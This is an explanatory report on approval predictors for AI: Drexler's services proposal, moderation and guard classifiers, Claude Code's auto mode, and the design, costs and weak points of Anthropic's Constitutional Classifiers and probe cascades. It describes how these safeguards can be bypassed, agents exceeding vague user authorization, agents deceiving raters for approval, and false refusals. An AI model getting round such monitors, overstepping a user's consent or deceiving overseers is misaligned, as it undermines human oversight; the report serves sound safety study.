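# Deployed safety classifiers and AI judges as predictors of human approval

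## What did the services proposal say a model of human approval would do?

An approval predictor is software that estimates whether a person or organization would approve of a text or an action, and returns a score or a verdict. That person or organization is called its principal, and might be a user who gave an AI system a task or a company with rules about what its platform will carry. Many approval predictors are now in use, from filters on social media posts to checkers that allow or block a coding agent's proposed commands. In 2019, K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a general argument for using them to keep very capable AI within limits people would accept.

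The argument belongs to a larger proposal, comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from how people build AI today, with research and development producing systems that each perform a task, or provide a service. Much of the earlier writing on superintelligence had instead pictured one artificial agent with its own goals, acting on the whole world. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a service as a system that does a limited job with limited resources in a limited time. The usual example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but would use it only to translate one text, and the job would end with the text. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI can take them over one by one, until there is a service that builds new services on request.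 The collection could then do whatever a general intelligence could do, without any single service having to be one. In Drexler's (2019) slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Drexler's proposal treats agents as optional products. He counts a self-driving car as an agent because it plans and acts toward a goal, and he welcomes it, but he denies that progress in AI has to come through agents. Shah doubted that services would stay ahead. Shah argued that deep learning systems trained end to end have worked better than those with a structure designed by people, so a single general agent should outperform the services at most tasks once somebody can build one. Drexler partly conceded in 2023, writing that language models had made general agents look more directly reachable and that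 their development seemed likely. He still holds the services view, though. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026) describes AI as a pool of resources, with competing models drawing up plans, people choosing among them with AI advice, and specialized systems carrying out limited tasks. The approval predictor does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because Drexler meant it to guide and constrain agents as well as narrower services.

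A model of human approval would let AI systems act on human ends without asking a person at every step. Drexler thinks explicit rules and direct instruction are inadequate wherever good behavior requires a broad understanding of human preferences. Asking a person each time would take more people than anyone could hire. *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), an essay on a related idea, points out that a single human going about the day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that AI labor on a useful scale would involve billions or trillions of such evaluations.

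Sections 22 and 23 of Drexler's report set out what such a model could do. He does not number or name his claims, but five of them are definite enough for the record of real systems to count for or against:

1. Separability. The predictor can be a component that is not itself an agent.
2. Useful defaults. Even a limited model gives sensible constraints on long-term plans and immediate actions.
3. Recourse. When the model expects people to care about something and is unsure whether they would approve, it can prompt a request for human advice, without overusing it.
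4. Learning. Adversarial challenges and pooled experience improve the model.
5. Scope. Criteria for approval may be simple for narrow tasks and intractable for tasks with broad effects, and the model judges the consequences a planner intends, not the ones nobody foresaw.

### Where the approval data would come from

Drexler starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that nearly all writing is about what people do and what others think of it. A machine that can read therefore has a vast supply of evidence about what people approve of. Drexler's examples include news, history, court records, science fiction, sitcoms, moral philosophy and security camera footage, which he says together cover millions of person-years of actions, events and responses.

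These sources differ in how much they record. An advice column comes close to a ready-made training example because it gives a situation, an action, and a verdict with reasons. A court record is similar, with an institution as the judge. Camera footage shows the action and, at best, a bystander's reaction. The sources also differ in whose approval they record, and an advice columnist, a legislature and a sitcom audience will often disagree. Drexler writes that a model for broad use must take account of the diversity of preferences, and even of how people regard one another's preferences. Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, therefore describes a model that predicts more than a yes or a no. Given a description of a situation or an action, the model predicts whether people would care about it and, if they would, whether they would widely agree that the result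 is bad, widely agree that it is good, or split. A predicted split describes public opinion, but a system that has to act or refrain still needs someone to decide whose view counts.

Existing text also contains little about situations that nobody has yet met or imagined. To fill this gap, Drexler proposes a crowd-sourced challenge to "fool the AI". A participant makes up a difficult case, the model predicts whether people would approve, and a wrong prediction becomes a new training example. The game is meant to collect cases at the edge of what the model can do, because more easy examples would teach it very little. It depends on players reporting the errors they find, but someone who finds the same error in a working system and stands to gain from it has good reason not to report it.

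The rest of the training data would come from ordinary use. Developers would centrally collect the successes, failures, complaints and advice from copies of a service running in many places, and train the next version on all of them. One user's correction would then benefit every other user, so corrections would be worth making and each person would need to make only a few. The deployed predictor would not need to learn while it judges. Drexler regards this separation of development from application as a protection, since it can keep the model out of feedback loops in which a system modifies itself. But it also means that a released version has no information about what has happened since its training.

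### A component that the planner consults

The talk explains separability more plainly than the report does. It treats the predictor as an oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions. A planning system sends it a description of a possible event, gets back a prediction of what people would think, and uses that prediction. Drexler allows that producing the answer might involve a good deal of reasoning, even superhuman reasoning. The predictor is still not an agent, because it pursues no goals in the world. It only turns a description into a prediction, much as the translator turns one text into another.

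Drexler cites a related idea, the approval-directed agent, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Predicted approval alone determines what this agent does, whereas in Drexler's scheme a service keeps its assigned task and the predictor supplies limits and priors (starting assumptions that more specific evidence can override). He thinks a general model of approval would help Christiano's agent too, because it could extend a few signs of approval for particular actions to unfamiliar domains.

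*Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* explains an advantage of predicted approval over approval received. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, a set of training methods from Christiano's program that the essay rejects while keeping the agent.) An agent that works to maximize the rating a person will eventually give it has an incentive to deceive or brainwash that person. If the person as they are today rates each plan before the agent acts, the plan to brainwash them gets a very low score, because they have not yet been brainwashed into approving of it. A predictor that a planner consults in advance should share this advantage.

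But a learned model has to stand in for the person because, as explained earlier, there are too many cases for the person to judge, and the essay leaves two problems with this unsolved. The model's ratings may differ from the person's actual view. The model is also limited by what the person knows, so it cannot rate a plan to explore a branch of physics the person has never heard of. Both problems also apply to Drexler's predictor. The first seems worse for an agent that searches for the top-rated action, since the winner among thousands of candidates is likely to be one that the model overrates. A predictor that only vetoes plans is less vulnerable to this, at least until a planner starts revising and resubmitting the blocked ones.

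### Approval of an event and prediction of the event

Twice, in sections 22 and 23, Drexler notes that predicting approval given an event is distinct from predicting the event. The difference is easiest to see written out. Let an action *a* have several possible outcomes *e*, and suppose for simplicity that approval depends only on the outcome. Then the chance that the principal would approve of what really follows is

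P(approve | a) = Σ P(e | a) × P(approve | e), summed over the outcomes e.

The approval model supplies the last factor only. Something else has to forecast what the action will lead to.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete old log files to free up disk space. There is a 98 percent chance that the files are junk, in which case the owner would approve with probability 0.99, and a 2 percent chance that one of them is the only record of a disputed payment, in which case the probability is 0.01. The overall probability of approval is about 0.97. A predictor given only the intended outcome returns 0.99, which is accurate for that outcome but leaves out the possible loss of the payment record.

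Drexler concedes that models of approval may fail to reflect unpredictable, unintended consequences, but he expects them to catch misguided or perverse plans. His report discusses a standard example from the AI safety literature, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer kidnaps human test subjects. Kidnapping is an intended step, so it appears in the plan, and a model trained on newspapers and criminal codes would predict that people would disapprove of it. In the talk, Drexler recalls Shane Legg of DeepMind remarking that such scenarios assume superintelligence without common sense. Drexler's argument seems right, but it assumes that the planner's description is complete. To address incomplete descriptions, he relies on separate AI systems, outside the approval model, that monitor and criticize plans.

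The other limit is scope. Drexler thinks it may be fairly simple to specify what people would accept from a self-driving car, but intractable to do the same for tasks that could affect society widely. For those tasks, he claims only that models of what people find acceptable could substantially mitigate some of the classic problems. Wei Dai challenged the proposal on this point in the discussion under Shah's summary. Shah had suggested services that would assess, among other things, how disruptive a new technology will be. Dai asked how anyone would build one, given how little training data exists and how poorly the past generalizes to new technologies and social situations. Shah had no detailed answer and relied on the general trend of AI systems taking on more complex tasks.

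Even a model that predicts human approval perfectly can endorse things that have bad results. Drexler warns that systems that provide what people think they want can do this, and compares them to news that spreads regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health.

### Two errors, a threshold and the option of asking

Drexler argues that a limited model of human approval can still provide useful defaults because it can be broad. In design work, for instance, he expects it to include standard features without being asked and to drop options with predictable and very unwelcome side effects. In a 2023 retrospective, he judged that the prediction had come true. He said language models provide models of human approval, and an AI system that consulted one would learn that maximizing paperclips, or happiness through forced brain surgery, is not an acceptable goal. Those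 are easy cases, and how useful the defaults are depends on the ordinary ones. There, a predictor can block an action its principal would have allowed (a false refusal) or allow one its principal would have stopped (a miss). The numbers below are invented and cover 10,000 proposed actions.

| | Predictor lets it through | Predictor blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal would allow it (9,900) | 9,801, correct | 99, false refusals |
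| Principal would stop it (100) | 10, misses | 90, correct |

The predictor refuses 99 of the 9,900 acceptable actions, a false refusal rate of 1 percent, and misses 10 of the 100 unacceptable ones, a miss rate of 10 percent. More than half of the 189 actions it blocks are acceptable, because acceptable actions are so much more common than unacceptable ones. It can therefore be fair to say both that the predictor is wrong about 1 percent of the time and that most of its refusals are wrong.

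Most predictors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks an action. Here the score, *p*, is the estimated probability that the principal would stop the action. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better model or better information reduces both. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss does harm M and a false refusal does harm F, blocking does less expected harm whenever *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F, or equivalently, whenever *p* exceeds F / (F + M). If misses are 99 times as harmful as false refusals, the threshold is 1 percent, and the system will rightly block many actions that are almost certainly harmless.

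Drexler suggests that an imperfect model of human approval should contain a more reliable model of human concern. It is easier to predict that people will have an opinion about an agent emailing the whole customer list than to predict what that opinion will be, and easier still to predict that nobody will mind how the agent names a temporary file. So the system goes ahead where it expects no concern. Where it expects concern, it follows its prediction of approval or disapproval if it is confident, and asks people if it is not.

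Whether this avoids overuse depends on the burden, A, that a question places on the principal's time and attention. Assuming the principal answers correctly, asking is worthwhile only when A is less than both *p* × M and (1 − *p*) × F. If a miss is still 99 times as bad as a false refusal, and a question is half as bad as a false refusal, the system should ask for every score between about 0.5 and 50 percent. In some lines of work, that could be a great many questions. If a question is as bad as a false refusal, the system should never ask. Drexler gives no figure for how much asking is too much. His scheme also needs the model to be unsure in the cases it gets wrong, and the training he describes doesn't guarantee that. Under either assumption about A, a predictor that puts *p* at 0.1 percent for an action its principal would have stopped lets the action through without asking.

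## Which systems in use today predict approval, and whose?

The calculations above assume the principal is known. In the systems companies now run, the principal may be a platform's policy team, a pool of paid raters, or the person who typed the request. These systems fall into four families. A moderation classifier scores user content against a platform's content rules. A guard classifier screens the inputs and outputs of a chat model or similar system, and can block them. A permission checker allows or blocks an AI agent's proposed action in place of the user. A model grader scores another model's output to evaluate or train that model.

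OpenAI offers developers a free moderation classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it takes text or images and returns a score for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. OpenAI also has a guard classifier called Safety Reasoner for its own products. It checks images and videos during generation and blocks unsafe ones, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

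Auto mode, a permission checker in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. Anthropic also used a model as a grader to compare auto mode with manual approval (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The model graded coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

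| System | Principal | Source of the labels | Output | What the verdict triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier: OpenAI's omni-moderation | OpenAI, which defines the categories | Expert annotation of real content, plus synthetic examples | A flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category | Whatever the developer chooses, such as filtering, human review or action against an account |
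| Guard classifier: OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | OpenAI, which writes the policies | Human experts' judgments of policy cases | A policy category, with reasoning | A block, or a choice of how the product should respond |
| Permission checker: Claude Code's auto mode | The user, within limits from Anthropic and the user's organization | Written rules and the user's own messages, in place of labeled cases | Allow or block | The action runs, or the agent looks for another way; repeated blocks return the decision to the user |
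| Model grader: Anthropic's session grader | Anthropic, which wrote the scales | Written descriptions of points on each scale | Two scores from 0 to 10 | An entry in a safety comparison, with no effect on the session |

The party whose approval a classifier predicts can differ from the party that acts on its verdict. In its developer documentation, OpenAI advises treating moderation scores as signals for an application's own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The developer therefore decides how much harassment to tolerate, using OpenAI's definition of harassment.

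### Policy, raters and consent

A policy predictor takes a written policy and an item, and estimates whether the policy's owner would rule that the item is allowed. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard of this kind that receives the policy as a set of rules with each request, so changing the rules can change the verdict on the same item.

A rater predictor estimates what the average paid rater would say about the item, so its output depends on who the raters are. Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, was trained on such ratings. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service. Policy predictions and rater predictions can differ over the meaning of a single word. Under OpenAI's definitions, hateful content about chess players is harassment, not hate, because chess players are not a protected group. A rater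 without those definitions might well call it hate.

A consent predictor estimates whether a particular user has authorized a proposed action, based on a record of what that user has said. Its estimate for the same action can differ between users, or change when a user gives a new instruction.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident that, with two added assumptions, illustrates all three. A user asked Anthropic's agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. Suppose a written company rule lets anyone delete a branch that nobody has changed for 90 days, and every selected branch qualifies. A policy predictor would allow the deletion. Suppose also that eight out of ten paid raters who see the request and the command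 think the agent is doing what the user asked. A rater predictor would allow it too. But auto mode would block it, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Conversely, a user might clearly tell the agent to send the company's source code to an outside service, which the company's policy may forbid. Anthropic now puts sending code or secrets outside the company in a category that auto mode is designed never to approve. A user who wants to do it anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode therefore predicts the user's consent only within the limits of what it predicts policy allows. According to Anthropic, organizations can also change the verdict by listing the code repositories, storage and domains they trust in the settings.

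Anyone reporting an error rate therefore has to state whose verdict counts as correct. Blocking the branch deletion is a false refusal if the standard is the company's rule, but correct if the standard is what the user authorized. The checker can also get one of these judgments right and the other wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had recognized the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user's words covered it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not mentioned overwriting the shared history.

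### Whether applying a policy is predicting approval

One might object that a policy predictor only applies rules, as a spelling checker applies a dictionary, and does not predict anybody's approval. On this view, its mistakes are errors about a text rather than about a person's judgment.

Some rules can be applied without any prediction. Claude Code, for example, allows file reads and searches from a fixed list of read-only tools without consulting the classifier. But content policies usually leave more to judgment. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network, using a policy of 177 rules in about 3,000 words. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers reconstructed part of the policy with details from Hive, the service that automates some of Bluesky's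 labels.

When given the full policy, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually gave a post the same label. When they differed, they tended to cite different rules. For example, if Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged which model's decision was better in each disagreement. Their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement had been 0.81 when the team originally labeled the whole collection. So the policy is clear on most posts, but careful readers disagree about how it applies to some.

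In those cases, the correct answer has to be what the policy's owner would rule, so a model trying to give that answer is predicting a judgment. Past rulings can replace much of the policy's text. Majumdar and colleagues also gave models examples of Bluesky's earlier decisions instead of the detailed rules. On randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with the full policy. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are violations with the share of violations that the model flags, and 1 is perfect.) Several weaker models did worse with examples. Both tests measured correctness against the researchers' reading of the policy rather than official rulings, and the researchers judged as safe about 16 percent of the posts that Bluesky had labeled.

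The objection is even weaker against older classifiers. OpenAI explains that a traditional safety classifier is not given the policy and has to infer the labelers' standard from thousands of labeled examples. According to research that *Just a strange pic* (2025) reviews, labelers also use personal and social reasoning rather than applying the rules mechanically.

A policy predictor predicts an institution's rulings, so it is not a full model of human approval. A moderator can rule that a post is allowed and still find it vile. The predictor is closer to a model trained on Drexler's court records than to one trained on everything people have written about each other.

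### When raters disagree

A rater predictor learns from people who often disagree, but developers commonly reduce their ratings to one label. If two out of three raters call a chatbot's reply harmful, the majority label is "harmful", just as if all three had. Suppose that 40 percent of people would find a reply harmful. The majority label from three randomly picked raters would be "harmful" about 35 percent of the time. Adding raters makes the label more stable, but with 123 raters it would be "harmless" about 99 percent of the time, and the views of the 40 percent would almost disappear from the training data. A large panel is more useful if the developer keeps the proportion of raters who found the reply harmful instead of the majority label.

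*DICES Dataset* (2023) provides over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with AI systems, from large and diverse groups of raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) used a part with 123 ratings per conversation and reports agreement among raters of only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of this disagreement may come from careless ratings, badly designed tasks or poor items rather than conflicting values, and *DICES Dataset* says more work is needed to separate these causes from sincere differences.

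With three raters this separation is impossible, because a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes this point about HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with three raters each. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes models overconfident on the posts where people disagree about whether something is hateful or merely offensive. The paper tested only that distinction, in one dataset, with one family of models. Safety classifiers and reward models (graders that supply a training signal) may have the same problem, but the paper stresses that this is a hypothesis.

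A panel's verdict also depends on who is on it. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a simulation using AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. For each demographic group, the simulation repeatedly drew five ratings per image from the group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set of five into a verdict. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that the comparison panels marked safe. White panels did not flag 17 cases that non-White panels did. Age groups did not differ much on explicit or violent images.

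A demographically balanced panel is not enough to solve the problem. In the DICES data, demographics were only weakly related to the safety ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that individual moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, though data on them is costly to collect. Its own analysis finds that culture matters even in datasets not designed to bring out cultural disagreement. The choice of items also matters. *PluriHarms* (2026) concentrates on cases where people are likely to disagree, which earlier datasets such as DICES had not systematically sought out.

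*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) showed how a classifier can use disagreement among raters. The system models each rater in a dataset, and a developer specifies a jury by giving seats to raters with particular characteristics. The system then draws many juries that fit the specification, predicts how each juror would vote on a new item, and combines the votes into a verdict. It also displays the range of outcomes. Using the same data, juries with different compositions can give opposite verdicts on the same comment.

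This partly meets Drexler's requirement that approval models take account of diverse preferences. It can show a division of opinion, and it makes visible whose opinions count, although the developer who assigns the seats still makes that choice. None of the four systems in the table outputs a predicted division of opinion. OpenAI's moderation score is the model's confidence that content falls in a category. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain what a post means, or that people who understand the post would disagree. Asking one more person could resolve the uncertainty but not the disagreement.

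### Guards that take the policy as input

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and run, lets the deployer choose whose approval it predicts. Each request contains a policy and the content to judge, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write rules about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site could write them about fake reviews. To change the rules, the deployer edits the text, whereas a traditional classifier would need retraining. Deployers can also use policies that someone else wrote. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies for the model.

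OpenAI admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reasoning through a policy is too slow and expensive for all the content on a large platform. Many of the 2026 successors omit the written reasoning. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) calls them decision models, meaning models that score predefined answers instead of composing a response. One of them, PolicyLM, is fast enough to apply a deployer's own policy to live chat. CoPE-B-S1 can check one post against many policies in a single pass (Zentropi, *Meet CoPE-B-S1*, 2026).

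Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives a similarly direct design, in which the deployer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The model assigns raw scores, z, to the answers "yes" and "no", and the software converts them into a safety score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

By default, anything above 0.5 counts as a violation. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes how training teaches the model to use the question. Training pairs the same harmful text with two closely related questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, so a model that had only learned to recognize generally unpleasant content would fail. For instance, a text about a kidnapping should get a "no" when the question is about physical harm.

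A guard can accept a new policy without following it. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard-Gen, one of the guards in its comparison, receives the policy but keeps its own fixed categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether guards follow the policy by keeping an image the same and changing the policy so that the correct verdict flips. Zentropi's own benchmark measures how closely models follow a supplied policy. In *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), CoPE-B-S1 scores 0.766 on this benchmark, close to the 0.777 of GPT-5.4, a much more expensive general model. Llama Guard 4, a guard trained on fixed categories, scores 0.045.

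Zentropi is evaluating its own product, but the Bluesky study supports the finding about Llama Guard. Using its own categories, Llama Guard flagged 11.5 percent of randomly chosen posts, while the researchers considered only 2.7 percent of the sample unsafe. With Bluesky's policy it flagged 7.5 percent, but its F1 score was still 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from. Shieldstral also did badly, despite its design. It had an F1 of 0.913 on its developers' test of unfamiliar categories, which used texts written by language models. On the random Bluesky posts it caught nearly all the violations but flagged 34 percent of all posts, for an F1 of 0.13. A guard that can tell neighboring categories apart may still have a different threshold for violations than a particular platform does.

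In the Bluesky study, general models flagged far more posts than people did when the policy gave the models only the names and short descriptions of the categories. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging. A deployer who writes one sentence about rudeness therefore leaves much of the decision to the idea of rudeness the model learned in training.

When several policies could apply, a person or a system also has to choose among them. *Jev-Guard* (2026) automates this choice with an editable tree of policies covering areas such as privacy, cybersecurity and legal compliance. The model first finds the relevant branch, then judges the content under the rules there. It chose the right path in 93.1 percent of test cases. In the rest, it could apply the rules it found correctly and still give the answer of the wrong principal.

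## How does a guard on a chat model reach its verdict?

The guards described so far receive their policy with each request. Anthropic instead trains the policy into its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described a first version in 2025 and a redesign in January 2026, both in enough detail to trace how they handle a request. Suppose a student asks Claude what mustard gas is and how hospitals treat people exposed to it. The subject is a chemical weapon, but nothing in the question would help anyone make one.

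### From a written list to training examples

The principal here is Anthropic, which writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content it would permit and forbid. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the list permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes a full constitution for chemical weapons, which forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, or with evading the controls on them. The permitted list is longer and includes kitchen chemistry and very basic information about chemical weapons. It even includes counterfeiting money, because this classifier has to rule only on chemical weapons. A verdict of "harmless" therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic would approve of the request.

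A language model trained not to refuse writes training queries for each category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. No person labels these examples one by one. A second model filters out any refusals. The developers then make more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add a fixed pool of harmless queries from contractors.

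Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the permitted list, keeping the contractors' pool in both cases. Including the examples improved the detection of jailbreaks by more than 40 percent. The likely reason is that developers set the threshold to keep false refusals under a limit, so a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold, which lets more forbidden requests through.

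The starting model also affects the result. Classifiers did better when built from a model that had only basic training on text than from one already trained as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues suspect that assistant training gives the model its own definition of harm, for example that any discussion of explosives is harmful. Something similar may explain why Llama Guard did worse on Bluesky's policy than the general model it was built from.

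Anthropic's classifiers learn from examples that a model generates from a few pages of rules, whereas Drexler expected a model to learn from a vast record of human behavior. Developers can easily add a category to the rules and retrain, but the training data will lack any kind of case that the rules omit and the model doesn't add on its own.

### Checking the question, then the answer

In the 2025 version, the student's question first goes to an input classifier, a fine-tuned copy of the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Software places the conversation in a template that explains the task and ends with an unfinished sentence, "The dialog was". The score is the probability the classifier assigns to ending it with "harmful" rather than "not harmful". If the score exceeds the threshold, the system blocks the request.

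Otherwise Claude starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer as it grows. Users see an answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one), so a check at the end would come too late. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The software stops the answer as soon as one estimate crosses the threshold, and it can't undo the stop if later text turns out to be innocent. Training reflects this. Early on, the prediction for the whole answer is the current estimate, but it gradually becomes the highest estimate so far:

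p(harmful | first t tokens) = max σ(z_s), over all tokens s up to t

Here z_s is the raw score after token s, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts a raw score into a probability.

When the classifier stops an answer, the user can still see the text that has already appeared. In a test on about 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, 117 answers had already given harmful information when the classifier stopped them. Stopping an answer promptly also depends on the software that carries out the verdict. During a trial of the prototype, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

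The prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the permitted list and reset the thresholds, and the refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than Claude's without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7 percent. Most of the increase came from processing input, because the conversations in the estimate averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, and the classifiers had to process all of them again.

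### Reading the guarded model's activations

Scoring questions and answers separately is a weakness because the meaning of an answer depends on the question. "Simmer for two hours, then filter" is good advice about soup but may be dangerous in an answer about a poison. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the preceding conversation. This cut serious bypasses per attempt by more than half, but it used 50 percent more compute than the pair it replaced because a larger model now had to check the output.

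The saving came from work that Claude does anyway. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text so far. Normally the system uses them to produce the next token and then discards them. A linear probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

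p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

In this formula, ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers at token t, joined end to end, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A single odd token can produce a very high score, so training averages the raw scores over 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which gives a probability of harm of about 4 percent. The odd token alone would give a probability above 99.9 percent. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

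The labels pose another difficulty, because each one covers a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two exchanges that both open with the same paragraph on the history of mustard gas. One continues with hospital treatment, the other with production. Ordinary training would meet the opening once with the label "harmless" and once with the label "harmful", and would push its score toward 50 percent, although the opening is harmless in both. The redesign instead weights each token's share of the training penalty:

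w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all tokens s in the exchange

where z̄_t is the averaged raw score and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. A low score on the opening now adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if the exchange turns harmful later. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot, as it should, because one alarm is enough to cut off the rest of an answer.

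### From a suspicion to a refusal

In the final design, which Anthropic ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. An exchange that scores above a threshold goes to a second stage, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic there. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

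z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the student's question gets a probe score of 1, equivalent to a 73 percent chance of harm, which is high enough to send it to the second classifier. That classifier processes the whole exchange, which is about medical treatment, and returns −5. The combined score is 0.55 − 2.25 = −1.7, or about 15 percent. This is below a final threshold of, say, 50 percent, so the student gets an answer. If the student had asked how to produce the gas and the classifier had returned 4, the combined score would have been 2.35, or about 91 percent.

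The probe's score is still used at the second stage because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, their scores were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and the combination caught more than either did alone. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is a good reason not to refuse a request on its score alone.

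In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade allows a request if the probe score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. One such cascade used the language model on fewer than 10 percent of requests and still had a lower weighted error than the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The error measure gives the false refusal rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate because attacks are rare, so the weighting doesn't mean the researchers consider a single false refusal worse than a miss.

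### What a cascade costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study at Anthropic, give the cost of a two-stage cascade as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange and f is the fraction that reaches the second stage. Let the second stage cost 1 unit. Before adding the probe, Anthropic's researchers tried a small language model as the first stage. It cost about a third of a unit and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounted for 77 percent of that. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore have saved little, and the way to save more was to make the first stage cheaper. A probe costs almost nothing, and with 5.5 percent passed on, the average comes to about 0.055 units. That is an eightfold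 saving, the same as the paper reports.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 system:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
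| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computation from the exchange classifier to the last design. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1 percent on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

If a cascade's first stage gives a forbidden exchange a low score, the better classifier never examines it, a drawback that the cost formula leaves out. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may need to defeat only the weaker stage.

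### What a refusal rate on live traffic measures

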